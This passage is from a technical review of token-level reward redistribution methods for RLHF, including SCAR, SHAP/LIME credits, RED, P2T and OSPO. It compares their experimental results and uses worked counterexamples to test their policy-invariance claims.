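| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scores highest on every task. It beats sparse reward by 2.41 points on reviews and 2.75 on summaries, but by only 0.38 on dialogue.

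The even spread beats sparse reward on reviews and summaries, though the 0.08 gap on summaries is within the margin of error. On dialogue it loses to sparse reward, 6.17 to 6.93, and so does attention. Token rewards alone therefore don't reliably improve on sparse reward here. SCAR beats the even spread by 1.54, 2.67 and 1.14 points. Since both methods pay rewards throughout the response, these gaps are the best evidence in the paper that the Shapley values put the reward in useful places.

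The error margins of ± 0.00 may not capture all the variation between training runs, since five seeds of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model rarely agree to two decimal places. On film reviews, the error margin for attention is ± 1.60, so SCAR's lead of 0.79 is weak evidence that SCAR is better.

### Reward scores and outside judges

The mean reward comes from the same reward model that the policy trained against, so a policy can raise it by writing better text or by finding text that the reward model overrates. Cao and colleagues therefore had other language models compare outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 summaries from the test set and preferred SCAR's to those from sparse reward in 61.2% of cases and to those from attention in 60.3%. For dialogue they used AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two answers to the same question. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SCAR's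 answers won 56.3% of the time against sparse reward and 54.9% against attention. With about 1,000 comparisons the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so all four results are clearly above 50%. They did not use a judge to compare SCAR with the even spread.

The formula used to train a reward model converts a gap in reward scores into a predicted preference, which can be compared with the judge's. A gap of 2.75 points between two summaries predicts a preference of $e^{2.75}/(1+e^{2.75})$, or 94%, but the judge's figure was 61.2%. For dialogue, the gap of 0.38 predicts 59%, close to the judge's 56.3%. The calculation is rough, because it uses average scores instead of individual pairs and because a language model may judge differently from the people whose preferences trained the reward model. Even so, much of SCAR's large gain on summaries probably reflects the reward model's biases,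 although the summaries did improve.

### LIME and SHAP with a search over the weights

The main use of LIME for token rewards is the work of Koo and colleagues, who combine it with SHAP. They do not pay the attributions out directly. They first pass them through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. A token with attribution $\phi_t$ gets the credit

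$$c_t = \frac{e^{\phi_t}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}\; r(x,y).$$

For "I like apples" the result is close to the original Shapley values.

| Credits | I | like | apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Even spread | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley values | 0.317 | 0.617 | 1.167 |
| Softmax of the Shapley values | 0.448 | 0.604 | 1.048 |

In other cases the softmax changes much more, because it removes the minus signs. A harmful token in a well-scored response then gets a small reward instead of a penalty, which loses the main advantage that SHAP and LIME have over attention. If the response's score is negative, the formula also reverses the order of the tokens. Suppose three tokens have attributions of 1, −1 and −2, which sum to a score of −2. The softmax gives the first token 84% of the total, so the only token that helped receives a penalty of 1.69, while the worst token receives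 a penalty of only 0.08. Average scores in the experiments were between 4 and 7, so this reversal would have affected only the poorest responses.

The softmax also evens out the credits in long responses. Suppose a 200-token response has a score of 6, with an attribution of 3 for one word and the remaining 3 shared equally among the others. The Shapley value gives that word half of the reward, but the softmax reduces its share to 9%. Koo and colleagues don't include an even spread of the reward as a baseline, so we can't tell from their results how far the softmaxed credits differ from an even spread in practice.

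Koo and colleagues then compute the token rewards as a weighted sum of the original reward and one or more of the SHAP, LIME and attention credits, with weights that add up to 1. When they don't search for the weights, they give the token credits a weight of 0.8, following the attention paper. To find better weights, they use Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts which settings look promising or uncertain, and tries one of those next.

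They ran 25 trials per combination. The first five used weights spread across the whole range, and the statistical model chose the weights for the rest. Each trial trained the policy on just 80 responses and then measured the average reward on held-out prompts. To save time, each trial continued from the best policy found so far, so a later trial's weights may look better partly because it began from a better policy. After the last trial, a full PPO run used the best weights.

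Koo and colleagues used the same OpenLLaMA policy and reward models as the attention paper for Anthropic's helpfulness data (HH-RLHF). For UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The scores below are average test rewards. The win rates are length-corrected AlpacaEval results that compare each model with the one that reinforcement learning started from. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn conversations that a language model grades.

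| Method | HH-RLHF score | HH-RLHF win rate (%) | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| Sparse reward | 5.94 | 48.70 | 4.35 | 57.64 | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.40 | 4.42 | 61.40 | 7.28 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 53.95 | 4.46 | 53.81 | 7.81 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.36 | 4.46 | 59.20 | 7.28 |
| Searched SHAP | 5.99 | 55.75 | 4.37 | 60.82 | 7.37 |
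| Searched LIME | 6.26 | 57.62 | 4.37 | 56.73 | 7.59 |
| Searched SHAP + attention | 6.47 | 56.90 | 4.48 | 51.08 | 7.71 |
| Searched LIME + attention | 6.30 | 54.09 | 4.45 | 55.03 | 7.03 |
| Searched SHAP + LIME | 6.58 | 56.28 | 4.51 | 64.82 | 7.61 |
| Searched SHAP + LIME + attention | 5.74 | 51.00 | 4.44 | 59.64 | 7.38 |

On HH-RLHF, SHAP and LIME alone each scored below sparse reward, and attention beat both. Combining SHAP and LIME with searched weights scored highest, at 6.58. Adding attention to that combination lowered the score to 5.74, below sparse reward. A perfect search would have avoided this, because it could have given attention no weight or put all the weight on the original reward. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to running too few trials for the number of weights. Searching also lowered the UltraFeedback scores of SHAP and LIME on their own, from 4.46 to 4.37, even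 though the search included the fixed weights that had produced 4.46.

The search has an advantage on the score columns because it picks weights using the same reward model that gives the final score. The win rates are a more independent check, and on HH-RLHF they were higher for the attribution methods than for sparse reward. Sparse reward raised the score from 5.40 to 5.94, but the judge preferred its answers to the starting model's only 48.7% of the time. SHAP and LIME alone had slightly lower scores than sparse reward but win rates of about 54%. Koo and colleagues suspect that the sparse-reward policy had overfitted to the reward model. On the questions closest to its training data, it won 56.3% of the time, with a margin of 4 points.

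The UltraFeedback results are less consistent. All the scores lie between 4.34 and 4.51, and the model trained with sparse reward scores almost the same as the starting model. SHAP combined with attention has the second-highest score but the lowest win rate. SHAP alone has the best MT-Bench result but a lower win rate than sparse reward. The table gives no margins of error or results from repeated runs, so differences of this size could easily be noise. SHAP combined with LIME is more consistent, with the highest score on both datasets and the highest UltraFeedback win rate.

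Neither LIME nor SHAP is consistently better. Without a search, LIME has the higher win rate on both datasets and SHAP has the higher MT-Bench grade. With a search, LIME leads on HH-RLHF and MT-Bench, and SHAP has the higher win rate on UltraFeedback. Their theoretical differences may matter little after the softmax. For example, the efficiency property no longer sets SHAP apart, because the softmax makes any set of credits add up to the score.

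### Value loss and the final token

Chan et al. and Koo et al. both found that token rewards sharply reduced the value loss, the error in the value network's predictions. They rightly take this as a reason for the more stable training, since PPO's advantages depend on those predictions. But a lower value loss is weak evidence that the credits are accurate.

Spreading the score evenly across the tokens, regardless of what each contributed, would also lower the value network's prediction error. Under sparse reward, the network must predict the full score from every point in the response. With an even spread, it has to predict only half the score at the halfway point, because the policy has already received the rest. If the network knows how much text remains but cannot tell good responses from bad ones until the end, its average squared error falls by about two thirds, since the average of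 $u^2$ is 1/3 when the remaining fraction $u$ runs from 0 to 1.

Koo and colleagues also examined how the reward was distributed across the tokens of an example response from UltraFeedback. Nearly all the versions left a large share on the final token. They suggest this is because the reward model computes its score at that token and training has shaped it around that position. The exception was the combination of SHAP, LIME and attention, which spread the reward more evenly because the search had given the original reward no weight. The combination of SHAP and LIME also highlighted the sentences explaining the choice made in the response, which is encouraging, though it is only one example.

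### Three papers, one dialogue task

All three papers train an OpenLLaMA 7B policy on the Anthropic helpfulness data with the same 3B reward model, so their scores are roughly comparable. The scores from Chan and colleagues are averages during training, and the others are test scores. The last column shows results for Shapley-based credits without a search.

| Paper | Sparse | Even spread | Attention | Shapley |
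|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | – |
| Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |
| Koo and colleagues | 5.94 | – | 6.24 | 5.91 |

The ranking changes from paper to paper. Attention beats sparse reward in two papers and loses in the third. The even spread beats sparse reward in one paper and loses in another, and on film reviews those two papers' results are reversed. Cao and colleagues' sparse reward runs also scored higher than every method Koo and colleagues tried, including the 6.58 from their best search. Training settings seem to affect the result on this task at least as much as the choice of credits.

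Shapley-based credits scored 0.38 higher than sparse reward in one paper and 0.03 lower in the other. Differences between the methods could explain this. SCAR keeps negative values and can group tokens into larger segments, while Koo and colleagues apply a softmax to token values and use mask symbols where SCAR uses blanks. The softmax is the most likely explanation, since it discards the signs and flattens the differences between values, but neither paper tested SCAR with a softmax or SHAP without one.

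The judged comparisons also vary. Chan and colleagues found that attention-based credit beat sparse reward in 69.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons judged by a language model. Koo and colleagues compared each method with the starting model and found that their results were less than three points apart. The correction for answer length may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

SCAR's gains on film reviews and summaries are larger and harder to explain by the choice of settings, but they come from models with at most 1 billion parameters and texts of a few dozen tokens. Even the dialogue answers stop at 256 tokens, about half the length of the easy mathematics solutions in the first section and a small fraction of the length of an agent's run. Whether the gains hold for these longer texts is an open question.

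### Later work

No later method that builds token rewards on LIME seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most similar method is Process-to-Token (P2T), which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. P2T estimates how much the reward would change if a padding symbol, which carries almost no meaning, replaced a single token. LIME's coefficients approach this quantity as its kernel becomes very narrow. P2T estimates the changes for all tokens at once from the gradient, the rate at which the reward responds to small changes in each token's numerical representation, so it doesn't have to rerun the reward model for each token.

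The reward model here is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. P2T gives each token in a step the step's reward $\mathcal R_s$ plus a bonus,

$$\mathcal R_s + \eta\, w_i\, \mathcal R_s,$$

where $w_i$ is token $i$'s share of the total influence in the step, ignoring signs, and $\eta=0.5$. Wu and colleagues then add this to GRPO's usual advantage. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 48.0% with GRPO alone to 53.8%.

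That comparison adds both the process reward model and the attributions. Under the formula, the attributions account for very little of the reward. In a step of 100 tokens, the average token has 1% of the total influence, so its bonus is 0.5% of the step's reward. Even a token with 20% of the influence gets a bonus of only 10%. Most of the improvement over GRPO probably comes from scoring the steps.

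Wu and colleagues also tried a version that kept the signs, rewarding tokens that raised the step's score and penalising those that lowered it. It did worse than the version that ignored the signs. They suggest this may be because the positive and negative terms within a step do not balance. The result is only weak evidence against the idea that negative credit always helps, because the bonus is so small and the gradient gives only an approximation.

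Other recent methods attribute rewards to tokens without using the reward model. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) addresses training on several rewards at once, each with its own checker. For each reward, the method runs the finished response through the policy twice, once with the information the checker uses, such as a reference answer, and once without it. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most between the two passes get most of that reward's advantage. This takes two passes per reward regardless of the response's length, and never requires scoring incomplete text.

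## Does redistributing the reward leave the goal unchanged?

SCAR and the method of Koo and colleagues are designed to give each response the same total reward as before, but at different points in the response. Both papers claim policy invariance, meaning that the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the original score. The claim holds for the total reward of each response, but PPO updates each token's probability using only the rewards from that token onward. With Shapley credits, this can push the policy towards the worse of two responses.

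### Potential-based shaping

Both papers rely on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. It concerns extra rewards that a developer pays a learner along the way, and it identifies a kind that never changes which behaviour is best. The developer picks a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

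$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. Language-model training usually sets $\gamma=1$, so the extra reward is simply the rise in potential.

In chess, the potential could be the program's lead in material. The program then gets 9 points for capturing a queen and loses 9 when its own queen is captured. If the potential is zero once the game is over, the program loses points equal to its remaining lead, so its total reward depends only on the result of the game.

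With $\gamma=1$, the extra rewards from step $t$ to the end add up to $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(s_t)$, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If $\Phi(\text{end})=0$, the reward-to-go at step $t$ changes by $-\Phi(s_t)$. This change is the same whatever the learner does next, so it can't affect which action is best. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the advantages also stay the same, since the average return from the state falls by the same $\Phi(s_t)$.

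All of this requires $\Phi$ to be a function of the state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, so $\Phi(s_t)$ must not depend on later tokens. Otherwise the amount subtracted could differ between candidate next tokens, which could change their ranking.

### Equal totals

Cao and colleagues start their proof from this theorem but never write down a potential. They take the difference between the new reward and the old one at each token,

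$$F_t = \alpha\, c_t - \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y),$$

and add it up over the response. By efficiency the credits $c_t$ sum to $r(x,y)$, so the differences sum to zero and each response earns the same total as before. Every policy therefore has the same expected total under both rewards, and a policy that maximises one maximises the other.

This argument is sound, and it doesn't need a potential. It is a case of return equivalence, an idea from RUDDER, a 2019 method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues for learning from delayed rewards. As Li and colleagues summarise it, two decision processes have the same optimal policies if they have the same expected return and differ only in how they spread the reward over time.

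The argument requires the credits to add up to exactly the response's score. Cao and colleagues meet this condition by setting the value of the empty coalition to 0, but they compute the credits with the SHAP package, whose attributions sum to the score minus the score of a fully blanked response. If the training code uses those attributions unchanged as rewards, the total for a response is its score minus $\alpha$ times the blanked response's score. This would be harmless if the blanked response's score depended only on the prompt, but SCAR fills absent positions with spaces, so longer responses have longer blanked versions. If the reward model gives longer blanked versions lower scores, longer responses receive a bonus that the original score doesn't contain.

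### A worse response with a larger reward-to-go

Even when the totals are exact, PPO credits a token without counting the rewards that came before it. In most applications this is sensible, because an action can't change rewards already received, and leaving them out removes noise. But the algorithm computes Shapley credits from the finished response, so an early token's credit depends on the tokens that followed it.

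A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A response has two tokens. The first is always A, and the second is either B or C. The reward model gives these scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0.6 |
| A, B | 1.0 |
| A, C | 0.8 |

One can think of A as a formula, B as a step that applies the formula and is worthless without it, and C as a rough estimate that earns most of its score alone. The better response is AB. The Shapley value of the second token is the average of what it adds to nothing and what it adds to A:

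$$\phi_B = \tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1.0-0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_C = \tfrac12(0.6-0)+\tfrac12(0.8-0) = 0.7.$$

Token A gets the rest, which is 0.5 in AB and 0.1 in AC.

With $\alpha=1$, the reward-to-go at the second token is 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C. If the policy writes each half the time, the average is 0.6, so B has an advantage of −0.1 and C has +0.1. PPO then lowers the probability of B and raises that of C. Under sparse reward the advantages would be reversed, with +0.1 for B and −0.1 for C. The value network can't correct the mistake, because it makes a single prediction after A and PPO subtracts it from both tokens' reward-to-go.

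Choosing B instead of C raises A's credit from 0.1 to 0.5, which more than makes up for B's smaller reward. But SCAR assigns that credit at A's position, before the choice, so the reward-to-go at the second token doesn't include it.

Mixing in some of the original reward helps. The second token's reward is then $1-0.5\alpha$ if it is B and $0.8-0.1\alpha$ if it is C. These are equal at $\alpha=0.5$, and the update favours C for any larger $\alpha$. Cao and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 or 1.0.

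The error systematically favors tokens that score well on their own. The Shapley value splits joint effects evenly, so a token that completes something earlier shares credit for the gain with tokens the policy has already written, while a token that scores well on its own keeps all of its credit. In the two-token case with $\alpha=1$, the update goes wrong whenever the worse choice's lead on its own is larger than its deficit in the full response. Here C leads by 0.6 on its own and trails by 0.2 in the full response.

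With more players the share of the last one shrinks. In the ten-step proof from the first section, completing the proof earns a reward of 1, but the tenth step gets only 0.1 of it. Suppose that after nine steps the policy could instead write a guess that scores 0.2 regardless of the earlier steps. The guess gets its full 0.2. With $\alpha=1$, PPO would therefore learn to abandon the proof and collect 0.2 instead of 1. (At $\alpha=0.8$ the tenth step earns 0.28, which is just enough.)

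The first token of a response never has this problem, since nothing comes before it. The problem also doesn't arise when the score is a sum of one number per token, because each token's credit is then its own number, whatever follows. The error comes from joint effects between tokens. How often these are large enough to reverse a preference in real training is an open question. SCAR's higher test scores show that any such errors did not stop the policy from improving.

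Crediting every token with the whole return would repair the update, but the redistribution would then have no effect. B would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and C would earn 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, which is the right order. These sums are the scores of the two responses, so every token would receive its response's full score, as it does under sparse reward.

### A potential that depends on the future

Koo and colleagues do write down a potential. It is the running total of the attributions,

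$$\Phi(s_t) = w\sum_{i=1}^{t}\phi_i,$$

with $w$ the weight on the attributions. Its rise from one token to the next is $w$ times the next attribution, which is what their method pays before the softmax. They conclude that every additive attribution method leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The 1999 theorem does not apply here because it requires $\Phi$ to be a function of the state, and the attributions come from the finished text. In the two-token example with $w=1$, the potential after A is 0.5 if the policy then writes B and 0.1 if it writes C, so the same state has two potentials. Without this requirement, the argument would cover any rewards, including random ones, because any list of numbers equals the successive differences of its running total.

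The proof also assumes that the running total up to a token approximates the reward at that point, but nothing in the attribution methods supports this. A surrogate with local accuracy matches the reward model on the complete response, but its running totals can be far from the reward model's scores for partial responses. In AB, the running total after A is 0.5, while the reward model gives A alone a score of 0.

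The proof also makes a smaller error by adding the attributions on top of the full reward, so a response with score $r$ would earn $(1+w)r$. This keeps the responses in the same order but makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model count for less. The method itself avoids this problem because its weights add up to 1.

### Softmax and surrogates without efficiency

The proof covers raw attributions, but the method first puts them through a softmax. The softmax keeps each response's total equal to its original score, even with LIME, so the equal-totals argument applies.

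It doesn't make the rewards independent of later tokens. In the example, the softmax gives B half of 1.0, or 0.5, and C about 65% of 0.8, or 0.517. The update still narrowly favours C, but only when the weight on the attributions is above 0.92. With Koo and colleagues' fixed weight of 0.8, the update favours B. The softmax moves the credits towards an even spread, and an even spread ranks two responses of equal length correctly.

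Spreading the reward evenly across tokens can still change the goal when responses differ in length. A token's share depends on the final length, which is not settled when the policy generates the token. Suppose that after the first token the policy can either finish a two-token response worth 1.0 or continue to a four-token response worth 0.8. In the two-token response, each token gets 0.5, so the one remaining token brings 0.5. In the four-token response, each token gets 0.2, so the three remaining tokens bring 0.6. The update therefore favours the longer, worse response. When scores are negative, the bias favours shorter responses.

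If a developer uses LIME coefficients as rewards without a softmax, even the total reward for a response can be wrong. For example, a response might state the right answer in two separate sentences and score 1.0. Removing either sentence leaves the score unchanged, so a surrogate with a very narrow kernel gives both sentences zero credit. A worse response with one half-right sentence scores 0.5 and receives a credit of 0.5, so it has the larger total. Crediting every token with the whole return would not fix this, because the objective has changed. Mixing in the original reward fixes it in this example only if the surrogate's weight is below 0.5.

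### RED

RED, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids these problems by scoring only the beginnings of a response. It pays each token the change in the reward model's score when the policy adds that token:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

RED applies the reward model's output layer at every position instead of only the last, so the usual single pass through the model provides all the scores.

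The potential here is the reward model's score for the text so far, and is set to zero at the end of the run. It depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written, as the theorem requires. In the example, B earns 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 and C earns 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so the update favours the better response for every mixing weight. A different score for A would shift both rewards by the same amount, so the gap would stay at 0.2. RED can be seen as a Shapley value that uses only one order of arrival, the order in which the tokens are written.

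The redistributed rewards add up to the response's score minus the reward model's score for the prompt alone, so their total differs from the original reward, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The difference is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't change which response is best.

Li and colleagues call their token rewards non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action don't determine them, because each reward also uses the score of the previous text. This seems mistaken for a language model, because the state contains all the text so far, so the state and the next token determine both scores. They don't determine SCAR's credits. Li and colleagues also write that any other redistribution could replace theirs as long as the total stays equivalent. This holds for the objective, but the two-token example shows that it doesn't hold for PPO's updates.

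RED still relies on a reward model's scores for unfinished text, but a bad score does less harm than in SCAR. If the reward model gives "the film was not" a very low score, "not" gets a penalty and the next word gets an offsetting reward. These swings add noise and can slow training, but they don't change which response is best.

In question-answering experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RED scored higher than sparse reward when judged by either the reward model or GPT-4. Attention-based credit did worse than ordinary PPO on this task. Li and colleagues also combined RED with RLOO, an algorithm that has no value network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. The gains were smaller than with PPO, perhaps because part of RED's benefit comes from making the value network's prediction task easier.

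### Rescaled advantages in OSPO

GRPO credits every token with the response's total, so paying that total in instalments would not change its updates. OSPO, which builds on GRPO, redistributes the advantage instead. Nath and colleagues give token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens the advantage

$$A_t = T\,\frac{\phi_t}{\sum_j \phi_j}\,\hat A,$$

where $\hat A$ is the advantage of the whole response and $\phi_t$ is the token's attribution. They state that OSPO preserves the optimal policy and keeps the guarantees of potential-based shaping.

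The paper's appendix proves only the much weaker result that the token advantages in a response average to $\hat A$. This prevents long responses from receiving weaker updates, but it doesn't preserve the policy's direction of learning, because an update acts on each token separately and an increase at one token doesn't cancel a decrease at another.

For example, suppose a search query begins with "blue midi dress", which scores 0.6 alone. The policy then adds either a neutral phrase, which leaves the score at 0.6, or a distracting phrase, which lowers it to 0.4. Both added phrases score 0 alone, and their attributions are 0 and −0.1, respectively. For simplicity, each phrase is one token and the group contains one query of each kind, so GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1.

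| | With neutral phrase | With distracting phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GRPO advantage of every phrase | +1 | −1 |
| OSPO advantage of "blue midi dress" | +2 | −2.5 |
| OSPO advantage of the second phrase | 0 | +0.5 |

In both queries the OSPO advantages average to the GRPO advantage, as stated in the appendix. Yet OSPO encourages the distracting phrase and gives the neutral one zero advantage, so the policy learns to write the worse query. This happens because a negative attribution times a negative advantage is positive. When a response scores below its group's average, tokens with larger attributions get smaller advantages, and the most useful phrase gets the heaviest penalty. This contradicts the remark by Nath and colleagues that a token with a larger attribution always gets a larger advantage. OSPO also has a variant that replaces the attributions with their ranks.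 In this example it would give both second phrases zero, which removes the wrong signal without supplying a correct one.

The appendix also assumes that the attributions sum to the reward, which OSPO's average over runs of neighbouring phrases doesn't guarantee. If three phrases are all necessary for a reward of 1, the formula gives 1/3 to the first and third and 0 to the second. Dividing by the sum makes the attributions add up to 1 but still leaves the middle phrase with no credit. OSPO's good search results are evidence that the method can work in practice, but the policy-invariance claim is unproven.

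### What sparse reward already gets right

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that a single score per response is enough to train every token correctly. In the notation used here, and without discounting, their theorem is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y')\mid y'_{\le t}=y_{\le t}\bigr]\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

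The left side is the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which to adjust the policy. On the right, $y'$ is a fresh response that starts with the same $t$ tokens as $y$. The correct credit for a token is therefore the average final score of responses that begin with these $t$ tokens. The score of the response the policy wrote is an unbiased estimate of that average. A single score may be far off, but the average over many samples is correct.

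The theorem assumes that the response's score is a sum of true token rewards, which need not be known, and that each reward depends only on the text up to its token. This excludes very little, since any score fits if all of it is assigned to the last token. The result is close to standard policy gradient theory, but it shows that sparse reward does not give the policy wrong information about individual tokens, contrary to a common impression.

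A lemma in the same paper, by He and colleagues, also explains SCAR's error. Adding a number to a token's credit leaves the expected gradient unchanged if that number depends only on the text before the token. Rewards already given normally meet this condition, so PPO can safely drop them. The Shapley credits of earlier tokens don't meet it, because they also depend on the current token and those after it.

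Redistribution can reduce noise. For example, a response might have 100 tokens, each of which raises or lowers the score by 1 with equal chance. The right choice at one token is worth 2 points more than the wrong one, but the other 99 tokens add noise with a standard deviation of about 10. Estimating that difference from final scores to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 responses. RED gives each token a reward equal to its own effect here, and so does SCAR, because there are no joint effects. The expected sum of later rewards is then zero at every point, so the value network has nothing to learn, and two responses are enough to compare the choices.

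A value network that predicted the final score perfectly would remove the same noise under sparse reward. Redistribution can therefore help most when the value network is poor or absent. It can speed up learning, and since no training run finds the best possible policy, faster learning can also lead to a better result. SCAR's large lead over sparse reward on summaries is compatible with the two rewards having the same optimum, because at least one of the runs evidently stopped short of it. Koo and colleagues similarly say that shaping does not guarantee better local optima but can make learning easier.

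He et al. ask whether the gains from earlier token-reward methods come from finer-grained credit or from extra information the methods introduce. This is a fair question about SCAR, since its thousands of extra calls to the reward model provide scores for partial texts that sparse reward never uses. RED also uses such scores, but in a way that leaves the goal unchanged.

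## Crediting phrases and reasoning steps

OSPO's updates can go wrong in principle, and its training results give some idea of how much this matters in practice. These results come mostly from shopping queries, whose phrases are easy to score separately. The steps of a mathematical argument are harder to credit because many make sense only after the earlier steps.

### How OSPO turns phrases into token advantages

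For each request the policy writes eight responses, and the retriever scores runs of neighbouring phrases from each query. The attribution of phrase $j$ is the plain average of what it adds to the runs next to it, including the empty one:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{S\in C_j}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $C_j$ contains every run $S$ that is still a run after $j$ joins it.

In the earlier example, "blue midi dress" scored 0.6 alone, 0.85 with "summer wedding" and 0.82 with both "summer wedding" and "elegant style". Suppose "summer wedding" scores 0.3 alone, "elegant style" scores 0.1 alone and the two together score 0.35. Then "blue midi dress" adds 0.6 to the empty query, 0.55 to "summer wedding" and 0.47 to the other two phrases together, so its attribution is 0.54.

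OSPO then divides the attributions by their sum and rescales them, using the formula from the previous section. The results below are for a response with a GRPO advantage of +1 in which each phrase is a single token.

| Phrase | Attribution | GRPO | OSPO, proportional | OSPO, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue midi dress | 0.54 | 1 | 1.91 | 1.5 |
| summer wedding | 0.27 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.0 |
| elegant style | 0.04 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

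The proportional version is the main one. The rank version orders the tokens from lowest to highest attribution and makes each token's advantage proportional to its rank. This caps each token's advantage at about twice the response's, which limits the damage from badly overestimating one phrase's attribution. But ranks are never negative, so a harmful phrase in a good query is not penalized.

A third version keeps the proportional formula but clips token advantages that lie more than two standard deviations from zero. Using ranks keeps the average token advantage equal to the response's advantage. Clipping can change that average, although Nath and colleagues state that both variants preserve it. For example, if a response has an advantage of 1 and its four tokens have 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the attribution, their advantages are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Clipping the first to 2 lowers the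 average from 1 to 0.8.

### Why the attributions are not Owen values

An Owen value needs predefined groups of players. OSPO has none, and its average gives every neighbouring run the same weight. For three phrases, adding up the attributions gives

$$\phi_1+\phi_2+\phi_3 = \tfrac13\bigl[\,2v(123)+v(12)+v(23)-v(2)\,\bigr].$$

This is 0.847 in the example, close to the query's score of 0.82, but only 2/3 in the earlier case where all three phrases are needed for a score of 1. In the ten-step proof from the first section, the first and last steps would get 0.1 each and the other eight would get nothing. Rescaling would then give the first and last steps half of the credit each.

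Another problem is that OSPO, by default, scores only runs of at most eight phrases and the full query. Calculating what a phrase adds to the rest of the query requires the score of a run one phrase shorter than the full query. In a query of ten or more phrases, that run exceeds the limit, so the full query's score is not used in the attributions. If all ten phrases of a query were necessary, every attribution would be zero and the rescaling would divide zero by zero.

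Nath and colleagues don't say what to do when the attributions sum to zero, nearly zero or a negative number. The sum can be negative even when the query's score is positive. Suppose the middle phrase alone scores 0.9, either outer phrase alone scores 0, the middle phrase with one neighbour scores 0.3, and all three score 0.1. The attributions are −0.27, 0.5 and −0.27, with a sum of −0.033. Dividing by that sum gives shares of 8, −15 and 8. If this query still beats its group's average, OSPO heavily penalises the only useful phrase. Clipping makes the penalty smaller but doesn't change its sign, while the rank version avoids the problem.

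In game theory, Roger Myerson's 1977 value for players linked in a network fits the restriction better. It counts a coalition with gaps as the sum of its connected pieces, so "blue midi dress" with "elegant style" would be worth 0.6 + 0.1, and then applies the ordinary Shapley formula. This method needs scores only for unbroken runs of phrases, though of every length, and its values add up to the full score. In the example, the values are 0.548, 0.223 and 0.048. If all three phrases were necessary, each would get a third of the full score.

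### Results on product search

Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on two datasets, ESCI and H&M. ESCI contains real Amazon queries. H&M contains purchase histories but no queries, so a Claude model wrote the queries. For each request, the retriever ranked a pool of about 100 products, and the reward was NDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1. When there is one right product, NDCG equals $1/\log_2(r+1)$, where $r$ is the product's rank, so first place scores 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33.

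The baselines include supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy good examples, and DPO, which trains it on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Model | ESCI | H&M |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 1.5B | 0.439 | 0.348 |
| Untrained 32B | 0.496 | 0.438 |
| Untrained 72B | 0.543 | 0.357 |
| Supervised 7B | 0.398 | 0.373 |
| DPO 7B | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| GRPO 7B | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| OSPO 7B, rank | 0.485 | 0.399 |
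| OSPO 7B, clip | 0.495 | 0.403 |
| OSPO 7B, proportional | 0.522 | 0.436 |

OSPO beats GRPO by 0.104 on ESCI and 0.057 on H&M. It also learned faster, reaching an NDCG of 0.85 on H&M in about 400 training steps, while GRPO took more than 800. However, the GRPO baseline is weak. On ESCI, the GRPO-trained 7B model scores below an untrained 1.5B model, as do the supervised and DPO models. The comparison leaves out the untrained 7B model, so it is unclear how much any of this training helped.

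GRPO reached a higher training reward than OSPO (0.760 versus 0.698), but its performance on test queries collapsed somewhere between steps 400 and 750. Nath and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the retriever. They note that GRPO's reasoning became shorter at about the same time while OSPO's stayed longer, and they credit OSPO's finer attributions for the difference.

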